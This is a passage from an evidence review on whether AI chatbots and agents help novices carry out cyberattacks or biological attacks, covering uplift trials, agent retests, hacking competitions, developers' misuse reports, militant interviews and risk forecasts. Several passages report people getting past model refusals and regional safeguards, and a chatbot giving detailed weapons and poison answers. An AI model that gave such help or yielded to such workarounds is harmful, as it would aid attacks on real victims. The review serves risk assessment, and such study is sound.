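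On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, a tier that included people with some cybersecurity background. These estimates are imprecise because the trial was small. If half of the 157 participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them. If 30% of those novices finished without AI and 48% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of 39. The margin of error for the 13-point gap between the tiers would be wider, at about 31 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

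Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, and this "onboarding" effect may matter more than the completion rates. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. If so, chatbots may mainly stop some beginners from giving up in the first hour, which would increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than any one person's chance of success. Two of the trial's recommendations follow from this: developers should avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and companies should prepare for attackers who persist longer.

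The smaller gains on later questions are harder to interpret because only participants who pass the early questions reach the later ones. If AI helps less skilled participants get that far, the AI group will include more of them on the later questions, and a simple comparison between the groups would understate how much AI helped.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants who completed one were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both comparisons exclude participants who failed.

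Half of the AI users encountered refusals. Of these, 40%, or about one in five of the whole AI group, needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

### A smaller trial that counted steps

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues used easier tasks and found a clearer effect. They designed eight tasks that a novice could plausibly complete, divided each into steps, and recorded 101 attempts by 38 novices. The novices used code from mid-2025 language models in some attempts and the internet alone in the rest.

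People with the models' code got 0.88 of a step further on average than people without it (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they did better on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform one without it, where 50% would mean no difference.

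These results are compatible with RAND's. Counting steps can reveal help that a completion rate misses, and both trials suggest that 2025 chatbots helped novices make some progress. But an attacker who gets one step further and still fails does no extra damage, so such uplift matters mainly for people who were already close to succeeding.

### The same attacks, carried out by agents

Sperisen and colleagues then gave RAND's challenges to agents running two publicly available Anthropic models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6, in Claude Code. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total.

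The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that had defeated even technical participants in 2025. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for at least 50 attempts at the full set.

One agent saved time and money by using the progress a different model had left behind on a target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning to organisations that only partly repair a system after an attack. It also means that not every success started from scratch, although the earlier model had done that work without a skilled human.

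### Why the change from chatbot to agent matters

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) calls modern AI systems "a universal adviser to help people do harmful things". A person with an adviser still has to do the work, and a mistake at any step can end the attempt even if the advice was good.

An agent does this work itself, so the user needs only to start it, give it a goal and occasionally restart it.

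Suppose an attack has ten steps. With a chatbot, a novice who handles each step correctly 80% of the time would complete 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰), while a technical user who manages 95% would complete 60%. Now suppose that an agent succeeds 90% of the time once it is running, and that 70% of novices and all technical users can get it running. The success rate would then be 63% for novices and 90% for technical users. Both groups do better with the agent, but technical users go from being more than five times as likely to succeed as novices to about 1.4 times as likely.

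*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examines 41 contestants who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour university competition. All 17 challenges were new, so nobody could have published the solutions. From 2,299 chat messages, the researchers concluded that poor prompts and missing context limited contestants more than the models' reasoning did. Novices tended to write vague requests and then repeat them in the hope of a better answer. A few people with little or no experience did much better by using the assistant to learn the concepts they lacked.

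Tang and colleagues also ran agents on the same challenges without a human directing them. The best of 12 combinations of model and agent software scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32 to run. Someone choosing a combination in advance might have done worse. The study had no randomly assigned group without AI, so it does not measure uplift.

RAND's comparison changed two things at once. The 2026 models were newer than those in the trial, and they worked as agents instead of chatbots, so RAND's results alone cannot separate the two effects. The university competition helps with this problem. Every kind of agent software in it did badly with weaker models, but performance varied widely between designs when the models were stronger. Both changes therefore probably mattered, and running the older models as agents might not have been enough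 to solve RAND's harder chains.

### What RAND's retest leaves open

No novices took part in the retest. RAND's researchers installed the agent, wrote the prompts and recognised when a process had hung, and a beginner might fail at any of these. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installing Claude Code may daunt some non-technical people, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain the steps. This seems right, since installing a program is far easier than breaking into a network. The claim about novices is still an inference, but researchers could test it cheaply by giving beginners an agent and the same three challenges.

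A practice challenge provides a target that someone has deliberately made vulnerable. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models solved nine of ten exercises, but performance fell and costs rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 when the agents had to search a broader scope. Several exercises had cost less than a dollar, so the extra expense would deter few attackers. The lower success rate matters more, because an unskilled user may not know how to redirect an agent that is searching in the wrong place.

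Agents can find flaws in real networks too. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a test in which an agent, ARTEMIS, competed with ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and outperformed nine of the professionals. About 18% of its reports were wrong, and a novice might not notice the errors. The researchers had built ARTEMIS, and existing agents did worse, so the result is better evidence of what agents can do than of what a beginner could achieve with a standard product.

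RAND's practice systems also had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests in which people detect intruders and respond. More recent tests fill only part of this gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had automated protection but no security team, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

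A security team might make a large difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that these results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Evasion also seems to have improved much less than the ability to break in. In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra passed 52% of its tests of evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the average score for finding and using flaws rose from 85% to 100%.

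Defenders can use the same agents to find and repair flaws before an attacker does. Sperisen and colleagues note that tests that measure only attacks miss this benefit, and the experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) argue that familiar security measures can largely control the risk. RAND limits its warning to unpatched systems, which have known flaws that nobody has repaired, and considers attacks on them by novices likely "very soon, if not now". The retest supports this narrower claim fairly well, but it does not show that a novice could defeat an organisation that is watching for intruders.

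### Do weaker or stronger users gain more?

IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a large competition, experienced teams gained a great deal from AI while less-skilled teams had weaker results. At first, this seems to contradict the idea that agents remove the need for skill, which should help weak users most.

*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, by the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams. All had the same 36 challenges in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that Hack The Box ran in November 2025. About 73% of the AI teams (87) and 46% of the human-only teams (441) solved at least one challenge.

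| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams, relative to human-only teams | Speed of AI teams, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

AI sped up the strongest teams the most, but teams using AI had their largest lead in challenges solved when the comparison included weaker teams. IT Brief reports that the weaker teams using AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because their agents got stuck in unproductive loops.

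The speed advantage across all teams is also uncertain. Hack The Box compared median times and reports a 43% advantage for the AI teams, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes them as marginally slower on average. If that average is a mean, a few AI teams stuck in long loops could explain the difference, because they would raise the mean much more than the median.

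Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 figure in an unusual way, by averaging the ratios of the two solve rates across challenges, which gives great weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 50% of human teams solve one challenge, while 5% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 1.2 and 5, so their average is 3.1, but the AI teams solved only about 1.3 times as many challenges per team. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports solve rates of 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

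The comparison was not randomised either. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so those that did may have been more skilled or more determined. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and some of them may hardly have tried. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies should train their staff to use AI.

The contest is also a poor guide to novices because Hack The Box grouped teams by where they finished, not by experience. A beginner with an excellent agent could count as "elite", while an expert with a badly configured one could finish near the bottom. The groups therefore cannot show whether AI helps beginners or experts more. If the company took the top 5% of AI teams alone, its figures for elite AI teams would rest on only six teams.

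The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32, so skilled people still had an advantage on the hardest problems in late 2025. The contest took place months before RAND's retest and used professional-grade challenges, many of which were probably harder than attacking a poorly protected business.

Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 competition used agents, although agents held only 2.7% of all accounts. These figures show who had adopted agents but not who benefits from them, and Hack The Box does not claim that agents caused those teams to finish near the top. Skilled people may have learned to use agents sooner, and that advantage may not last.

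Other evidence, including imprecise estimates from RAND, suggests that weaker users can gain more. Che and colleagues report that among people who completed tasks both with and without the models' code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain could be regression to the mean, in which people who did badly once, partly through bad luck, tend to do better the next time even without help.

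In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined records from picoCTF, a large student competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years. Among teams from US middle and high schools, the share rose from about one in five to half in a single year. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, but they could not see which tools people used for each challenge.

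Some of the 2026 contestants entered agents that they apparently could not supervise. The agents submitted wrong answers faster than any person could, and the organisers disqualified some of the contestants.

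## Records of real misuse

Companies that run hosted language models can see part of how criminals and extremists use them against real victims. Records of these cases are the most direct evidence of whether people with few resources use models to cause harm, since trials and competitions use willing participants and practice targets. But the records are much less complete than the data from a trial.

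### How a case becomes public

Most published cases come from developers. An automated system flags an account, investigators examine its activity, and the company bans the user if it concludes that they broke its rules. It then publishes a small selection of cases and may pass information to the authorities or other companies.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean group that automated checks stopped before it sent any prompts. Staff found a Chinese group only by searching for suspicious activity themselves, and that group's campaign against Vietnamese targets lasted nine months. The number of groups that both methods miss is unknown.

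The published cases are also unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents the most notable and novel cases and cautions that they "aren't typical misuse". Such cases can prove that a kind of misuse has happened at least once, but not how often.

Each developer sees only how people use its own models. Users can switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one, and they do much of their work without any model. Anthropic might see someone write a malicious program and never learn whether the program infected a computer.

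The records also lack a comparison group. Anthropic tries to judge uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it cannot observe the same criminal working without AI.

Anthropic also has an interest in how readers see these cases. Publishing them makes it look vigilant, and it uses the biological cases to argue for the kind of vetted access that it already offers. In the same September report, it accuses several Chinese competitors of copying its models. But a company may also prefer to leave out its most embarrassing failures, so the published cases could make misuse look either more or less serious than it is. Outsiders cannot tell which because they cannot read the conversations.

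### Ransomware and extortion in 2025

In Anthropic's August 2025 report, the clearest case of misuse by someone with little technical skill involves a UK-based seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and charged between $400 and $1,200. According to Anthropic, the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix problems without Claude, yet offered a capable product.

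Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from the conversations. This is reasonable, although a skilled person might also ask for help with everything to save time. The report gives no figures for sales or victims. It is therefore good evidence that an apparently unskilled person could make and market ransomware, but much weaker evidence about the harm that followed.

A seller can also pass the benefit on to customers who never use a language model and so never appear in a developer's records. But criminals could buy ransomware long before AI, so one more supplier may have added little to what those customers could already do.

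In the report's best-known case, an extortionist used Claude Code and may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month. They included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The extortionist stole data and threatened to publish it, demanding between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more. He or she also used Claude to help decide which data to take and how much to demand. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

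This person was probably not a beginner, because they gave Claude standing instructions on their preferred methods. Anthropic concludes that one operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. It says such attacks would be harder and slower for an individual to carry out by hand, but does not claim they would be impossible. The case is therefore better evidence that Claude reduces the labour an attack requires than that it reduces the skill required.

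The same report also covers skilled people, including a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well and relied on Claude to write malicious software. Samples appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the developer may have been using the software against real people.

North Korean remote workers used false identities to get jobs at Western technology companies and send their salaries home. Anthropic found that some apparently could not write basic code or a professional email without Claude, although the scheme used to depend on people with years of training. The workers had state backing, so they were not low-resource actors. But their employers kept paying them, which is an outside check on the quality of their work that the ransomware case lacks.

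### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot reveal a trend, so Anthropic also studied a larger group of accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the activity of 832 of these accounts with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. It excludes banned accounts for which there was too little detail to make the comparison.

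| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Used AI to write malicious software | 560 accounts (67%) |
| Used AI to move deeper into a network after breaking in | 54 accounts (6.5%) |
| Average number of techniques, least skilled users | about 16 |
| Average number of techniques, most skilled users | about 20 |
| Rated medium risk or higher, first six months | 33% |
| Rated medium risk or higher, second six months | 56% |

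Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports the small difference between 16 and 20 techniques. Anthropic takes it as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who lack the skill.

The figures support that only in part. They are counts of what people used the model for, and someone can try 16 techniques without getting any of them to work. The number of techniques is also a poor guide to danger, as Guru and colleagues point out. A state-sponsored spying campaign received their maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. So a small gap in the number of techniques does not show that unskilled users are nearly as dangerous as skilled ones.

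The selection of accounts probably narrowed the gap as well. Unskilled people who gave up after trying one or two things would have left little to analyse, so the study would tend to leave them out. There is also no equivalent figure for unskilled attackers before AI.

The rise from 33% to 56% depends on how the risk score is calculated. Guru and colleagues add points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They add these rather than multiplying them, as the risk chain does, so that a person who has built working malware still gets a high score when there is no known victim. The higher scores in the second half of the year therefore show that the activity became more worrying, but not that more attacks succeeded.

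Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The odds of a medium or higher rating rose by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.50 (33.5 to 66.5) to 1.28 (56.1 to 43.9). Better detection could explain all of this if Anthropic's chance of catching and including a riskier user, relative to a low-risk one, rose by the same factor. A change that large seems unlikely but possible, because Anthropic was building new detection tools during the same period.

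Searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing (tricking people into giving up access) became 8.6% less common. This fits Anthropic's view that criminals are starting to use AI in the later stages of their attacks. The risk has probably increased, but it is unclear by how much. The study also describes the number of people using AI for cyberattacks as growing, but its data can't establish this because they only show shares within a selected group.

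About 80% of the banned users had misused Claude Code, a coding agent. RAND's first trial overlapped with the study period but gave participants only chatbots, so it probably underestimated the help available to criminals who were already using agents.

### Lone operators in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) who targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring. This one person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took at least 12 gigabytes of data. About 140,000 entries from one campaign platform revealed users' political opinions. The hacktivist then built a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

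This is the strongest published example of one person causing serious harm with a model's help. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from paying customers, so the hacktivist paid little for computing. Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers, but the case does not establish what this person could do before using Claude. A lone attacker is short of labour and perhaps money, but may already be skilled.

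The same difficulty arises with two undergraduates in China. Their group targeted roughly 50 organisations and set up automated searches for software flaws, one of which found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A computing student might match the "basic technical background" in the companies' biological thresholds, but one of the two had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic also describes the whole operation as espionage.

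A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a method that had worked once. The attacker tried to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. The attacker had a record of earlier break-ins, so AI helped an already experienced criminal work faster and attack more targets.

Cases like these suggest that one or two people can now run operations that used to need a team. The evidence is weaker for the broader conclusion Anthropic draws from them, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from stolen data, and a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

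Nearly all the misuse involved Anthropic's weaker models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may explain this, but so could limited access, the short time some of these models had been available, or misuse that nobody noticed.

### What outsiders can check

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual review of security breaches, includes some results from the study of banned accounts. Anthropic worked with Verizon, so agreement between the report and the study on those results would not be independent evidence.

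Press coverage has a similar weakness. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relies on Anthropic's account of the cases. Its headline is also broader than these admittedly untypical cases can support.

Outsiders can sometimes confirm that an attack took place, but only the developer can see what the model contributed. In July 2026, Microsoft described the method that a Russian espionage group used against hotel guests, and Anthropic reported in September that the group had relied on Claude for much of its work. Microsoft's account makes it more credible that the attack took place.

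Other developers also find criminals and propagandists on their services, though not always the same kinds. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned romance scammers, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. Some users had posed as law firms or US officials. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes an operation that supported the Chinese government's priorities and asked ChatGPT for comments insulting a dissident, which the models refused to write. These cases of scams and propaganda are poor evidence about the use of models to break into computers.

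The University of Edinburgh found that coding assistants mostly help criminals who are already skilled. This finding is a more useful check because it does not come from a developer. It is compatible with Anthropic's cases if most criminals gain little and a few gain a lot, since developers would naturally publish cases involving those few.

The cyber records establish that people with little apparent skill have used models to make malicious software, and that individuals have used them to attack many organisations. It is unknown how much of the resulting harm would have happened without the models.

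### Five biological cases

Anthropic says it knows of no company that published evidence before September 2026 that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The lack of published cases before then was therefore weak evidence that nobody had tried. Anthropic has now described five possible cases, all involving working scientists, but does not claim that any of them intended harm.

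| Subject of the research | Help from Claude | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread | Later, editing of research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Data analysis and study planning | Confined the user to weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A complete draft grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
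| Animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding medicines | A catalogue and a design tool | Little effect |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | Computer design and progress reports | Little effect |

Unlike low-resource actors, these scientists had training and institutional support, and the orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment laboratories. The cases are more relevant to whether models help experts, the concern of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, than to whether they help novices.

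Even for experts, the evidence of uplift is limited. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher received mainly clerical help. Claude contributed more to the orthopoxvirus grant application, supplying its central hypothesis and experimental design. But the application only proposed work, and Anthropic does not report that Claude's help led to a dangerous result in a laboratory.

Anthropic became suspicious because the researchers hid their locations to get around its regional restrictions, and because one of them told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. But people in blocked countries have an obvious reason to hide their location even if their research is harmless. Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its regional rules.

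In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before publication, as calling the users state-sponsored biological weapons developers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". Klein's position fits the published evidence better. In 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

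None of the five cases involves a novice, but this is weak evidence about how many novices try. Anthropic's biological classifiers are meant mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, and a crude request that is blocked at once would make a poor case study. Anthropic also observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be unsophisticated.

### Questions to ChatGPT about weapons and poisons

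CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation, published in July 2026, which found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make or use biological weapons and poisons, and that it had given detailed answers. Experts in biology and counterterrorism who reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

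The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also reports that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025, then lowered the rating that autumn. Employees reportedly thought even school biology students could follow some of the instructions.

This is much closer to the low-resource threat model than Anthropic's five cases. It is also useful evidence because it did not come from a company choosing its own examples. The OECD's incident database includes the story as *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), but that entry is an AI-generated summary and adds no independent confirmation.

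Asking a question is much less than carrying out an attack, and some of the users may have been curious, testing the safeguards or writing fiction. CybersecAsia notes that the purpose of similar requests at other companies is unclear. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and US law did not require it to. The bans therefore did not lead to police inquiries that might have established what the users intended.

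A user who gets an accurate answer may still be unable to carry it out, as the many failures in the 2025 laboratory trial suggest. Those failures are less reassuring about poisons, because some may be much easier to produce than a virus. Combining poisons and biological weapons in one count of "hundreds" therefore makes it hard to judge the danger of a mass-casualty attack.

The Decoder also leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or mostly make existing information easier to find. The Journal's findings show that people were interested and that safeguards failed, but they do not include an estimate of uplift.

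### Boko Haram and other violent groups

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions in north-eastern Nigeria. The former members reported using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to plan attacks, repair weapons, improve explosives and work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

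Foreign jihadists held training sessions on using the models between 2023 and 2025, including one for around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Both factions set up special units to question the models and pass advice to commanders, while most lower-ranking fighters had no access. The interviewees said that the models sometimes refused requests but that trained users found ways to get answers.

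Under this arrangement, a few trained people can ask questions for hundreds of others, so a group can get uplift from AI without every member being good at using it. The novices in most trials worked alone, so those trials may underestimate what an organised group could get from the same models. Boko Haram also has more resources than a typical low-resource actor, including foreign contacts, weapons and paid subscriptions to several AI services.

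The interviewees believed that AI had contributed to more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. But Juelich did not measure the size of the improvement, and she does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former fighters may also credit AI with improvements that came from experience. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* mentions the internet and the expertise of foreign and local fighters as other sources of know-how.

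Unlike developers' records, interviews can reveal use that no company detected. Their main weakness is that they depend on memory and honesty. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the Boko Haram interviews to 2025 and 2026, and much of the use they describe predates the strongest current models and safeguards. The study does not test whether the group's ways around refusals would still work.

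Boko Haram's use of AI was conventional. The study does not report a biological weapons project, but some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons. The study is evidence that a violent group will adopt AI tools eagerly and that some of its members might want to use them for such weapons.

Anthropic reports that members of a weapons group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. They already had expertise and hardware, so this was not a novice project. The case shows that an effort can still fail in physical testing, but it also suggests that such a failure need not end the attempt if the group can return to the model for help.

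Chatbots have also come up in investigations of individual attackers. DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Finland in May 2025 had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account before the attack, according to Mother Jones (2026). Victims and their families are suing the company. The ban did not prevent the shooting, and neither case establishes that a model increased the attacker's ability to do harm.

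### No completed biological attack

There appears to be no public record of a completed biological attack linked to a language model. The closest case is a plot in India that police stopped in 2025. Inc. reports that officers arrested a doctor who was planning to use a plant toxin in crowded parts of major cities, and that investigators recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. As a doctor, he was not a novice, and his use of ChatGPT does not show whether it gave him information he could not have found elsewhere.

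The absence of a completed attack is more reassuring if many people have seriously tried. If ten groups had independently attempted a biological attack with a model's help and all had failed, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10), the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 100 such failures, the upper limit would be about 3%. The hundreds of people who questioned ChatGPT cannot be counted as attempts, because nobody knows whether any of them went on to obtain materials.

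*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. The Boko Haram interviews fit that description, since members reported many small improvements to things they already did. It is less clear that this pattern would hold in biology, where small improvements could leave no visible trace until someone completed the last difficult stage.

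The evidence of harm is much stronger for cyber misuse, where the records include real victims, than for biological misuse. The biological records include expressions of interest, some dangerous answers and at least one apparent plot, but no demonstrated success by a novice. Developers and police could improve this evidence by following up a sample of the people banned for biological requests and recording how many had a plan, materials or access to a laboratory. Even a rough count would help to separate curiosity from attempts, which is impossible using only the number of banned accounts.

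## What forecasters and experts expect

No one is known to have caused an epidemic with a language model's help, so researchers cannot estimate the yearly chance of this happening by counting past cases. Governments and companies still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and they rely partly on forecasts.

Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" in *Dark Speculation* for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They also describe a harder problem, which is that analysts cannot give a probability to a kind of disaster they have not imagined.

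*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that many anticipated threats come from speculation about worst cases, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That is a good reason to doubt predictions of exotic attacks. But chatbots are also cheap and accessible, and Boko Haram adopted them quickly, so the historical pattern does not clearly support the sceptics.

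### The 2025 estimates of epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects and tests predictions, has asked the most specific questions about biology. Its study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various developments would change that likelihood.

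| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

If the yearly chance stayed the same for a decade, 0.3% would add up to about 3% and 1.5% to about 14%.

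The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A world in which half of non-experts can make influenza virus is surely more dangerous than one in which a model scores well on a written test, yet the experts' median estimate was slightly lower for it. This could be noise, since the two figures are close and there were few experts. Or respondents may have raised their estimates by a similar amount for any alarming scenario, without working out how much worse one was than another.

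According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. A test with SecureBio then showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

o3's score does not show that the yearly risk had risen to 1.5%. Someone who thinks a result is five years away will probably imagine a model with many other abilities too. The respondents were estimating the danger from that imagined model, and o3 may have reached the score without those other abilities. FRI surveyed 77 people some months later, after o3 had passed the test, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3%.

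Safeguards lowered the experts' estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points), which suggests that they had a lot of confidence in prevention. But the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to assume that the law required the most advanced models to be proprietary, that developers protected those models against attempts to get round refusals, and that major economies made companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA check customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't apply to a world in which people can download capable models.

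### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

The 0.3% forecast can't yet be checked against an outcome, but the 2025 laboratory trial answered a related question. FRI asked three groups to predict the share of novices in the trial who would complete all three core tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet alone | With AI |
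|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Every group overestimated both rates, and the error was much larger for the novices with AI. The overall median of 27% was about five times the actual rate.

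The trial was small, so chance could explain some of the forecasting errors. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, there would still have been about a 9% chance that five or fewer of the 76 novices succeeded. Chance is unlikely to explain the errors in the forecasts about AI. Even if the true success rate with AI had been the superforecasters' 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes in a trial of this size would have been less than 0.5%.

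The forecasts look better as predictions of uplift. The overall medians imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, the superforecasters' medians 2 times, and the virologists' 1.3 times. All three ratios lie inside the trial's wide confidence interval, so only the forecasts of how many people would succeed were clearly too high.

The virologists' error is surprising because critics of the tacit knowledge argument say specialists exaggerate how hard laboratory work is for outsiders. These virologists instead expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without any AI. They may have forgotten how difficult the work was when they were beginners. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Superforecasters still ranked lowest and virologists highest in more than 75% of the simulated samples that Parry and colleagues used to check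 the order. One trial is not enough to show that forecasting skill is more useful than knowledge of the subject.

### How the result changed their estimates of risk

FRI also asked the 77 respondents to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

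Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

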